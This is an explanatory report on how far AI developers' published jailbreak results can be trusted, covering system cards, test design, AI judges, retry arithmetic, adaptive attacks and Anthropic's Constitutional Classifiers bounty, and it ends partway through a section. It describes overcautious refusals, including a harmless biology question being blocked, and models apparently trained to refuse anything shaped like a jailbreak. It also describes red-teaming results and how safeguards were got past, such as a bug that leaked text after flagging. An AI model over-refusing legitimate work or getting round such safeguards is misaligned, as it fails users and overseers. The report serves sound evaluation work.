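# Can AI developers' published jailbreak results be trusted when they have commercial or political stakes?

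## What developers publish about jailbreaks and what depends on it

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block, such as working help with a cyberattack. AI companies test their models for jailbreaks before and after release and publish some of the results. Customers, investors and governments rely on these results but usually cannot repeat the tests, and a company usually stands to gain from reporting a good result.

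### Jailbreaks and safeguards

Safeguards are the measures that stop people from misusing a model, and developers combine several of them. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests or answers and block those they rate as harmful. Monitoring flags accounts or conversations that look like abuse, sometimes only afterwards. Access limits restrict the riskiest abilities to users the developer has vetted. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that developers layer safeguards so that if one fails, the others may still prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm.

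Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which allow the company to offer it to everybody, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations that want Mythos for work in those fields have to apply. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

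Jailbreaks vary in reach. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology, though testers set the exact threshold differently. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared it to a recipe. Davies was describing techniques that carry a user through a harmful process needing many exchanges with the model, rather than ones that produce a single toxic remark. How much any jailbreak matters also depends on uplift, meaning how much the model's output helps an attacker beyond the tools already available. If the model only repeats what a search engine would have found, it provides almost no uplift.

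No major developer claims that its safeguards are perfect. In December 2025 Davies reported that his team had jailbroken every model it had tested. Jailbreaking had become harder, with one model taking about ten minutes and another, released six months later, taking more than seven hours. But he said that attackers had found more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress, and he expected this to continue.

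Part of the difficulty is that nobody can try every possible prompt. One working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, but a null result, where testers don't find what they were looking for, leaves open whether someone else would have found it. The other part is that a developer can make a model harder to jailbreak by making it refuse more, but this also makes it less useful to ordinary users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" set off the filters on Claude Fable 5. So a developer has to strike a balance between blocking too little and blocking too much. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* covers a filing in which Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate. Anthropic warned that attackers might get around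 its classifiers and monitoring, or that these might go out of date or fail through human error.

### Who does the testing

Testing a system by trying to break it is called red-teaming. Developers do much of it themselves, and Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported in November 2026 that much safety testing in general still takes place inside the companies. An outside tester is anyone else who tests the model, whether paid, invited or acting alone:

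- Government institutes, chiefly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for risks to public safety and national security, often before release.
- Specialist organisations test by invitation or under contract; SecureBio, for instance, looks at biological misuse, and Gray Swan builds automated red-teaming tools.
- Academic researchers mostly work on models that are already public and write up what they find as papers.
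- Bounty hunters look for jailbreaks in return for a reward from the developer.
- Lone jailbreakers need no invitation and tend to post their results on social media.
- Customers and rivals test products that they depend on or compete with.

### Where results appear and who checks them first

Developers publish jailbreak results mainly in a system card, also called a model card, a document released with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The developer writes the card and decides when it is ready. The decision behind it gets some internal review. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review whether the combined protections are sufficient, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Outside testers may contribute findings, but no regulator has to approve the text before it appears. Corrections tend to come after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude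 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a change log within two days, listing corrections to mislabelled figures and a test setting. A launch announcement usually condenses the card for a wider public. Anthropic's Fable 5 announcement referred readers to the card for the full safety tests and followed its own summary with feedback from customers who had tried the model early.

Research papers go deeper into a single method, such as a new kind of classifier. If a developer submits a paper to a journal or conference, independent reviewers read it before it is published there. Many papers appear online before this review or without it, when only the company and its co-authors have checked them. Reviewers normally judge the write-up and do not rerun the attacks.

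In a bug bounty, the developer pays outsiders for jailbreaks that meet its rules. It can then report how many people took part and what they found. The developer normally writes the rules, judges the entries and controls the announcement, so the participants are the only outsiders who could notice an error, and they may not be free to speak about it.

Statements during a jailbreak dispute come out quickly, and neither side has to have its claims checked by an outsider first. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

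Regulatory filings get the most formal scrutiny. A company that wants to go public must disclose the risks to investors, and Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Lawyers, the banks that manage the sale and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) all review the text, and the SEC must finish its review before the company can go public, as Anthropic noted when it submitted its draft. The SEC's staff check whether the company has disclosed what the law requires, but they do not run jailbreak tests. Such filings also mostly cover what might go wrong and contain little about the results of any particular test.

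### What a jailbreak section looks like

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a fairly typical example. OpenAI published it on 3 September with Astra, then the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The safety overview at the front states that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence appears later, under "Robustness", where the part on jailbreaks fills about two pages of a document that runs to more than 70, according to its table of contents.

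OpenAI first defines jailbreaks as "adversarial prompts designed to circumvent model refusal training and elicit harmful assistance". It then says that its tests measure only one layer of protection, because they attack the main model directly, without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the public product. The company adds that these other layers make a successful jailbreak much more difficult.

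OpenAI then reports two tests. The static one uses fixed sets of hostile prompts on biological, violence and cybersecurity risks. Other AI models, including an automated attacker named GPT-Red, were instructed to jailbreak GPT models and wrote the prompts. Half the prompts in each set came from an attacker that wasn't used to produce Astra's training data, so OpenAI can check whether what Astra learned extends beyond the attacks it trained on. A table gives the proportion of attacks each model refused, with a range for statistical uncertainty. OpenAI cautions that the two older models were bound to score lower because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

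In the multi-turn test, the attacker probes the model and adapts its approach to the answers over several turns. OpenAI gives the attacker a limited number of attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. A chart shows how the pass rate changes as that limit rises. OpenAI concludes that Astra is its most robust frontier model to date on both tests. The next pages cover prompt injection, a related attack in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's request.

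Developers often publish a shorter version of such results separately. In a post about the same model, OpenAI gave one figure for its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, the refusal rate, which was 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many researchers report the reverse, the attack success rate, which is how often attacks are judged to have produced harmful output. It can be calculated as a share of attack attempts or of attacked requests, and the choice can change the number a great deal.

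System cards sometimes report unfavorable results too. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had adjusted how readily two new models refuse high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave OpenAI credit for reporting this plainly.

### What depends on a result

Customers want a model that attackers cannot misuse but that does not refuse legitimate work. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both adjusting that balance while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Two months later, Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, with safeguards that the company called as robust as before. Investors also have large sums at stake.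 CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported expectations that Anthropic's value could top $1 trillion, and the company itself warned that a failure to manage safety risks could damage its business. Governments can affect whether a model reaches the market at all. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government. The temporary suspension of Fable 5 in the same month left investors worried that the government can shut Anthropic down, a concern that Roytburg (2026) put in the headline of *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*. Governments are also buyers, so a developer can lose contracts as well as permission to release a model after a public failure. Rivals gain when a competitor's safeguards look weak, but they usually have other ties to that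 competitor. NDTV Profit noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power while major cloud providers compete with it. The same three companies are helping Anthropic draft a common scale for judging how severe a jailbreak is.

### True, complete, sufficient

Someone who asks whether a jailbreak result can be trusted may want to know whether it is true, complete, or sufficient to support the conclusion drawn from it. A result can meet one of these standards and fail another.

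Selective disclosure means publishing true results while leaving out unfavourable ones. For example, a developer might accurately announce, "Outside testers spent 300 hours on our new model and found no universal jailbreak," without mentioning that another team, working on the same model in the same month, found one in two days.

Another invented company runs 5,000 hostile prompts from a fixed list and gets 12 harmful answers. It publishes the whole list and all 12 failures under the headline "Criminals cannot misuse our model". It ran no other tests, so the report is complete as well as true. But the result doesn't support the headline, because a criminal would go beyond the list, rewording prompts and trying again, and the company never tested for that.

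Whether a published result is complete depends on what the reader needs to know. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio gave several versions of the model a set of requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch biological misuse. Every version with full production safeguards refused all of them. An early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused, which meant that the model's own training was adding little protection on that task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio published both the production result and the early result with the classifiers off. The production result alone would have been accurate, and perhaps enough for a customer who wanted to know how the finished product behaved, but it would not have shown what might happen if the classifiers failed.

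Reports about the same model can also seem to contradict each other because each has sufficient evidence only for a narrow claim. Davies said his team took around five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and around ten minutes on other harmful requests. A system card showing strong resistance in biology and a social media post showing a vile answer from the same model can both be accurate, but neither is enough to judge the whole model. Someone who posts one bad answer under the words "safeguards broken" is claiming more than the evidence supports, like the company with the 5,000 prompts.

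The three questions also require different evidence. To find out whether a result is true, someone has to repeat the test or inspect its records. Completeness is harder for an outsider to judge, because the developer may never have mentioned some of its tests. A careful reader can often tell from the publication alone whether a result supports its headline, provided the developer has described what it tested.

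## How definitions and test design change the published figure

An attack success rate depends on which requests and attacks testers choose, how many attempts they allow and what rule they use for calling an answer harmful. Each choice can change the figure without anyone misreporting a result. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to a medical study that measures survival after two years for a new drug and after three years for the old one. Both survival rates may be correct, but they can't show which drug is better. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, found mismatches of this kind in well-known jailbreak studies.

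### Which requests count as harmful

A jailbreak test starts with a list of requests that the model is supposed to refuse. If some of them are harmless, a well-designed model will answer them, and each answer will count as a successful attack. This raises the published figure and makes the model look less safe than it is.

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests for a large jailbreak study, all meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the requests "succeeded" without any jailbreak. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Chu and colleagues had used this category to conclude that jailbreaks got around OpenAI's ban on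 political uses more than 80% of the time on two of its models.

A tester can also lower the figure by choosing only the most blatant requests, which models refuse most reliably, or by leaving out a subject where the model is weak.

The published figure also depends on the developer's own policy, because a response counts as a jailbreak only if the safeguards were meant to block it. Anthropic has published a list of the cybersecurity harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. Such policies can change between versions. Anthropic explained in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that this model would let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, even though its safeguards otherwise covered the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's. An outsider who judged Fable 5.1 by Fable 5's rules would count this permitted help as jailbreaks.

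If a test contains only harmful requests, a model can also get a perfect score by refusing everything. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives on legitimate requests. An attack success rate would not have shown the false positives or their reduction. Block counts are also hard to interpret, because they include both attackers and ordinary users whom the classifiers stopped by mistake. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, but those drops don't show whether the safeguards became weaker.

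### Which attacks testers try

Some tests send harmful requests in plain form, while others use jailbreaks, and this choice can change the success rate greatly. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested each of twelve models with 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak prompts that others had published. The success rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 1.8% to 9.4%. For the smallest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it rose from 11.8% to 70.8%.

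Pal also compared the odds, or the number of successes for each failure. The published jailbreaks multiplied the odds by about 6 for the least affected model and about 18 for the most affected. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the plain test was a decent guide to which models were weaker, but it made all of them look much safer than they were under attack.

The choice of attacks also affects the figure. Developers can train a model to refuse jailbreaks that have circulated for a year, so a test made up of old ones tends to produce a low figure. If the tester reports the share of all attacks that succeed, adding weak attacks lowers it too. For example, if 20 out of 100 attacks work and the tester adds 900 weak ones that all fail, the success rate falls from 20% to 2%, although the same 20 attacks still work.

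### How many attempts the attacker gets

Suppose an attack has a 0.5% chance of working per attempt. Each attempt fails 99.5% of the time, so the chance that 200 independent attempts all fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. One tester could report "0.5%" and another "63%" for the same model, and both would be correct. In general, if *p* is the chance of success per attempt and *k* is the number of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

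The lower number reflects a typical attempt, but the higher one is more relevant to a determined attacker, who needs only one useful answer out of 200.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers sometimes directly compare success rates measured with different numbers of tries. Huang and colleagues had reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an older method. But they had collected 392 answers per request for their method and counted a request as broken if the most harmful-looking answer passed as a success. The older method got one final answer per request. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once about 98% of the time. The new method may still have been better, but the comparison couldn't establish that.

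The Microsoft researchers then tested whether repeating a request would work without a jailbreak. They put each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, 50 times and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies used different judges and some of the requests were harmless anyway. Still, much of the jailbreak methods' apparent success may have come from repetition.

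The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that every request has the same chance of succeeding. In practice, some requests are much easier to unblock than others. The table shows three imaginary models, each with an average success rate of 0.5% per attempt.

| How the 0.5% is spread | Requests broken after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 200 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 0.5% chance | 0.5% | 4.9% | 63% | 99% |
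| Half have a 1% chance, half have none | 0.5% | 4.8% | 43% | 50% |
| One request in 200 always works, the rest never do | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

For the last model, a request that fails once will always fail, so retrying doesn't help. Converting a per-attempt figure into a per-request figure therefore requires knowing how the successes are distributed across requests. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect in real data when they varied the randomness of Llama 2's answers. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at around 20% for most settings, but the rate for 49 attempts per request rose with the randomness, because more requests went from having practically no chance of success to having a small one.

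Attackers can also learn from earlier attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. If the chance of success starts at 0.5% per attempt and doubles after every 50 attempts, the attacker has a 98% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts, compared with 63% if the rate stays at 0.5%. Monitoring can lower the attacker's chances by limiting the number of attempts. If the developer closes an account after ten suspicious attempts, the chance of success at a constant 0.5% is only about 5% per account, although the attacker may be able to open another one.

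A developer can avoid most of this confusion by showing how the result changes with the number of attempts, as OpenAI did in its multi-turn test of GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether the attackers adapt to the defence

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attackers study the defence, see what fails and change their approach. Static tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and a developer can run the same attacks on two models. But they usually give lower attack success rates, because the attacks aren't adapted to the defence.

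In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

A published figure can be misleading even if nobody cheated. A team that builds a defence tests it against the attacks it knows about and keeps improving it until they fail. The resulting near-zero attack success rate mostly shows how well the team has dealt with those particular attacks. Attacks tailored to the defence don't exist yet because the defence is new. The designers are often best placed to invent them, but they may overlook the weaknesses they left in the design. Good adaptive testing is also expensive. Nasr and colleagues noted that automated attacks are slow and that expert humans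 regularly outperform them, but that large-scale human testing costs a lot to organise.

Developers know about the problem, since several researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write the paper. The 90% figure doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed against commercial products. The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for some attacks, access to a model's inner workings, which customers of a closed model don't have. They also tested each defence alone, whereas developers normally combine several. Some of the 12 defences were designed to stop prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The result is better evidence against the original near-zero claims than for any particular real-world success rate.

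### Who judges the answers

Testers then have to decide which answers were harmful. With thousands to check, they usually use another AI model, known as a judge. The success rate will be too low if the judge misses harmful answers and too high if it flags harmless ones.

The two kinds of error don't necessarily cancel out. The measured rate is the number of harmful answers the judge catches plus the number of harmless ones it wrongly flags, as a share of all answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both truly fail half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. If the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second system, the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks worse, although the two are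 equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

The same paper cites a study in which judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. It also cites evidence that AI judges favour their own output, which matters when a developer has its model grade itself.

False alarms distort the measured rate most when real successes are rare. If 1% of answers are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the measured rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. Pal calculated that a false-alarm rate above about 1.8% would account for every success that the best models in his study showed on plain requests. If two system cards report rates of 1% and 2%, the difference may therefore come entirely from the judges.

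Testers also have to decide how to count answers that are neither refusals nor real help. Small models often produce garbled text that contains harmful fragments. When Pal subtracted all the incoherent replies, the success rate against the smallest Qwen model fell from 70.8% to about 40%, and the model moved from worst to third worst of the twelve. Pal also cites a study in which a stricter judge cut one attack's success rate on an older OpenAI model from 93% to 69%.

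People write the grading rules, and those rules can be wrong even when a human does the judging. After Anthropic reported lower scores for its newest model on some tests with harmful requests, thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, suspected that the model was often right and the rubric wrong. That may be true, but anyone could say the same about an inconvenient score. People with no stake in the result would have to read the disputed answers to settle it.

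### Whether customers use the system that was tested

Testing a bare model will usually produce a higher attack success rate than testing the full product with its classifiers and monitoring. The gap can be wide, as SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra showed.

The instructions and tools given to a model also affect its results. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful requests when Anthropic tested it with nearly the same instructions it has on the Claude.ai website. In Claude Code, the company's programming tool, it refused 84.3% of malicious requests. The two tests used different requests, so the setting doesn't explain the whole gap, but a company that quoted only the first figure would still mislead programmers.

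A user's access level can completely change the result. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). With the safeguards that ordinary users face, the system blocked all 50 runs at the first prompt. With the settings for approved defenders, four runs succeeded, and with those for approved penetration testers, 34 did. The experiment didn't involve jailbreak attempts, but it shows that a result for "Opus 5.5" means little unless the tester states which safeguards were switched on.

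The way a model runs can also change the published figure. Pal ran most of the small models in compressed form on a free cloud service and reached the large ones through commercial hosts, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of size from that of the set-up. He also sent identical prompts through five cities and found no effect of location, though his test would have missed a shift of a few percentage points.

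### The MLCommons benchmark

A shared benchmark can fix many of these choices in advance, so that every model faces the same test. MLCommons, an organisation that develops common tests for AI, has built one for jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and gives the first full results. Its authors come from universities and companies, including Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models tested were Google's.

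The MLCommons benchmark starts with 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations. Testers send each request to the model in plain form and then again in versions altered by known jailbreaks. They report the "resilience gap", which is how far the share of safe answers falls under attack. The plain requests provide a baseline, so readers can distinguish a model that jailbreaks weaken from one that already answered harmful requests. All eight models tested were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. MLCommons left out closed models partly because their terms of service may forbid such testing.

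Across all models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The increase was largest for violent crime, where the rate went from 1.56% to 16.67%. But 24 requests to eight models produce 192 answers, so the 1.56% represents only three answers, and a few different ones would have changed it considerably. The rate also varied widely by type of attack. The two most effective categories produced unsafe answers 35.7% and 32.8% of the time, and four others between 12.0% and 14.9%. MLCommons counted each attack separately. The same answers would have given a higher figure if it had counted a request as broken whenever any of the attacks worked.

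Oddly, three large models, Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than they did to plain requests. Maple and colleagues warn that a developer may achieve this by training a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Such a model can score well without becoming better at recognising harm, and it may turn away legitimate users. Because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe", the researchers recommend reading resilience scores alongside measures of capability.

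They don't claim that the three models did this. The models may have been robust or unable to interpret the altered requests, or the judge may have misclassified their answers. Testers could narrow this down by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreaks, because a model that was only reacting to the format would refuse those too.

The judge is the benchmark's weakest part. When the researchers compared it with human ratings of 859 answers, it had missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They had deliberately tuned it to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, accepting more false alarms. But these error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because at those rates the judge would flag 37.9% of answers even if a model gave only safe ones, and it flagged only 18.65% in the main run. Its false alarm rate must have been lower there, perhaps because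 more of the answers were plain refusals. The headline figure therefore contains errors that readers can't correct using the published rates. The human ratings are also limited, because although nine people rated the first 40 answers and mostly agreed on whether they were unsafe, only one person rated the rest.

An earlier version of the benchmark found a gap of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues advise against comparing the two versions to claim that models have become more than twice as resilient, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. They also couldn't always reproduce the success rates that the attacks' inventors had published, partly because some researchers count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal as a success, while others require the answer to do what the attacker wanted.

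### What readers can compare across system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a system card for a leading model in the first three days of September 2026, but their main statements about jailbreaks have little in common. Anthropic wrote in the summary of its Fable 5.1 card that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". OpenAI reported refusal rates for sets of hostile prompts in its GPT-6 Astra card.

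Anthropic's and OpenAI's results can't be converted into each other because they measure different things on different systems. Anthropic's statement concerns the most serious problem anyone found. It depends on how hard the testers looked and on where the company draws the line for "critical", a grade on a severity scale that it drafted with partners. The statement would still be true if testers had found a dozen less serious jailbreaks. OpenAI's percentages measure how often attacks failed. Even if most failed, one of the rest could have succeeded disastrously. Anthropic's statement also covers Fable 5.1 with its safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra without its classifiers.

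Haiku 5.5's 99.71% and the 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI gave for Astra on cybersecurity jailbreaks don't show that Anthropic's budget model is far more resistant than OpenAI's flagship, because they come from different kinds of test. Anthropic used its standard harmful requests, with nearly the same instructions as on the public website, while OpenAI used actual jailbreak attempts. Using the 84.3% from Claude Code instead would make Astra look more resistant, but that comparison would be equally meaningless.

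Results in a single card can also give different impressions of safety. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, gave undesirable answers to its standard harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. This doesn't contradict the statement about critical jailbreaks, which concerned Fable 5.1 and cybersecurity. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic described the model's cyber safeguards as about as robust as Fable 5.1's. In the same summary, it disclosed that Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate of the models it compared for malicious requests on coding and computer tasks, in tests without the extra production safeguards. Quoting either statement alone could make Opus 5.5 sound very safe or very unsafe.

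The most useful comparisons are between models that the same developer tested in the same way. For example, OpenAI's refusal rates for Astra and its predecessor are reasonable evidence of progress against cybersecurity jailbreaks. They may exaggerate the improvement, though, because of the bias against older models that OpenAI acknowledged in its card.

Comparisons between developers need one team to run the same test under the same rules for everyone. Outside projects such as FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard attempt this for weapons and cyberattacks. A system card table that lists several companies' models may not meet that standard. Anthropic notes in the Fable 5.1 card that its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' own publications or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself. Nasr and colleagues cite work published by xAI in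 2025 as an example of testing with a fixed set of known attacks. If a rival put a number from such a test next to its own result from an adaptive test, xAI's model would probably look safer than it was, even if both companies had reported their results accurately.

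## What it shows when testers find no universal jailbreak

Developers often report that testers spent many hours attacking a model and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic made claims of this kind about Fable 5 in June 2026. Such a result is evidence about how hard a universal jailbreak is to find, since these testers didn't find one in that version of the system with the time and reward they were given.

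According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every model it tested, and these jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. So when testers find no universal jailbreak, it is better to conclude that one is hard to find than that none exists.

### Three tests of Constitutional Classifiers

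The best-documented null result concerns Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic developed to stop universal jailbreaks. They are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic used AI models to generate many example requests and answers based on these rules, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

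Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe an automated test and a bounty. In the automated test, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of jailbreak prompts seeking answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The test was static, though the researchers made it fairly hard by dropping prompts that failed even against a model without safety training and by including kinds of attack that the classifiers hadn't seen in training.

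Attackers could adapt in the bounty, which Anthropic ran with HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. Anthropic invited 405 people and counted 183 as active because they sent at least 15 requests and had at least three blocked by the classifiers. Over two months, they tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak had to produce such answers to all ten questions. None of the 113 reports submitted met this standard.

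Anthropic put the testers' effort at "over 3,000 hours". Sharma and colleagues' central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based it on usage logs and the hours testers reported, and warn that it may be too high.

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. It reported 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of attempts. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak. It called another's technique borderline, because the technique needed substantial changes for some questions and, for the last question, needed parts of the answer. The other two had used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the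 Test*.

The bounty and the demonstration tested different systems. The bounty's prototype covered all four kinds of weapon. It was too strict to sell, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. For the automated test, the researchers trained smaller classifiers on chemical weapons alone and gave them many more examples of harmless topics. These classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The demonstration also covered only chemical weapons.

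The paper's abstract gives the 3,000 hours of testing and the 0.38% refusal figure within a few lines of each other. Sharma and colleagues write that the testing was on an "early" system and that the low refusals came from "enhanced" classifiers, but a hurried reader could easily assume both figures describe the same system.

### What counted as a universal jailbreak

The bounty's finding of no universal jailbreak depends on how Anthropic defined the term. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers required full detail, no report had more than five. So nine people may have had a universal jailbreak if the term means getting most of the questions answered at half detail, but nobody had one if it means all ten at half detail or most of them at full detail.

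Sharma and colleagues argue that many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Participants had learned to earn points from the automated grader using long, general answers that never addressed the harmful question. The published examples support this, but this also means the grader was unreliable in the cases that mattered most.

One report did seem to meet the full standard. Anthropic found that a software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of text, after the classifier had flagged an answer. It didn't count the report, because the classifier had worked. That makes sense if the question is whether the classifiers can recognise harmful answers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company now treats jailbreaks caused by such failures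 as legitimate vulnerabilities.

Inferring safety from a null result requires further assumptions. Sharma and colleagues imagined a weapons project with 50 steps, all of which had to succeed. Based on their best tester's results, they assumed that an attacker would get full details for 60% of the steps, with a 95% chance of success on each, and partial details for the rest, with a 50% chance on each. The average is 77% per step, compared with 95% with an unguarded model. This difference compounds over 50 steps, and they estimated that the classifiers would make success about 100,000 times less likely.

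The researchers call this an illustration and note that real attackers can recover from mistakes. If the attacker can try each step three times, and each try is independent, the success rate per step rises to 98.8% with the classifiers and 99.99% without them. The chance of completing the project is then about 54% with the classifiers and 99% without them. Retrying would help less if the attacker kept getting the same bad advice, but the large benefit in the original estimate comes mostly from allowing only one try.

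### How much 3,000 clean hours can rule out

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. Divide *T* hours of testing into very short intervals of length *d*. The chance of finding nothing in one interval is 1 − λ*d*, so the chance of finding nothing in all *T*/*d* of them is (1 − λ*d*)^(*T*/*d*). As the intervals get shorter, this chance approaches e^(−λ*T*).

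A high rate of finding universal jailbreaks would make a null result unlikely, so a null result puts an upper limit on the rate. By convention, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the highest rate that would still produce a null result 5% of the time. That rate, λ, satisfies e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, where *T* is the number of hours of testing, so λ*T* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and the limit is about 3/*T*. For 3,000 hours without a find, the limit is about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

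One universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours isn't especially rare. At that rate, 200 people each spending five hours a week attacking the system would find one a week on average. To bring the limit down to one per 100,000 hours, a developer would need 300,000 hours of testing without finding any, or about 150 people working full time for a year.

The results of the bounty and the demonstration also conflict less than they seem to. If both systems were equally strong and the true rate was one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, as in the demonstration, a 3,000-hour test would still find none about 44% of the time.

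### Why the real limit is weaker

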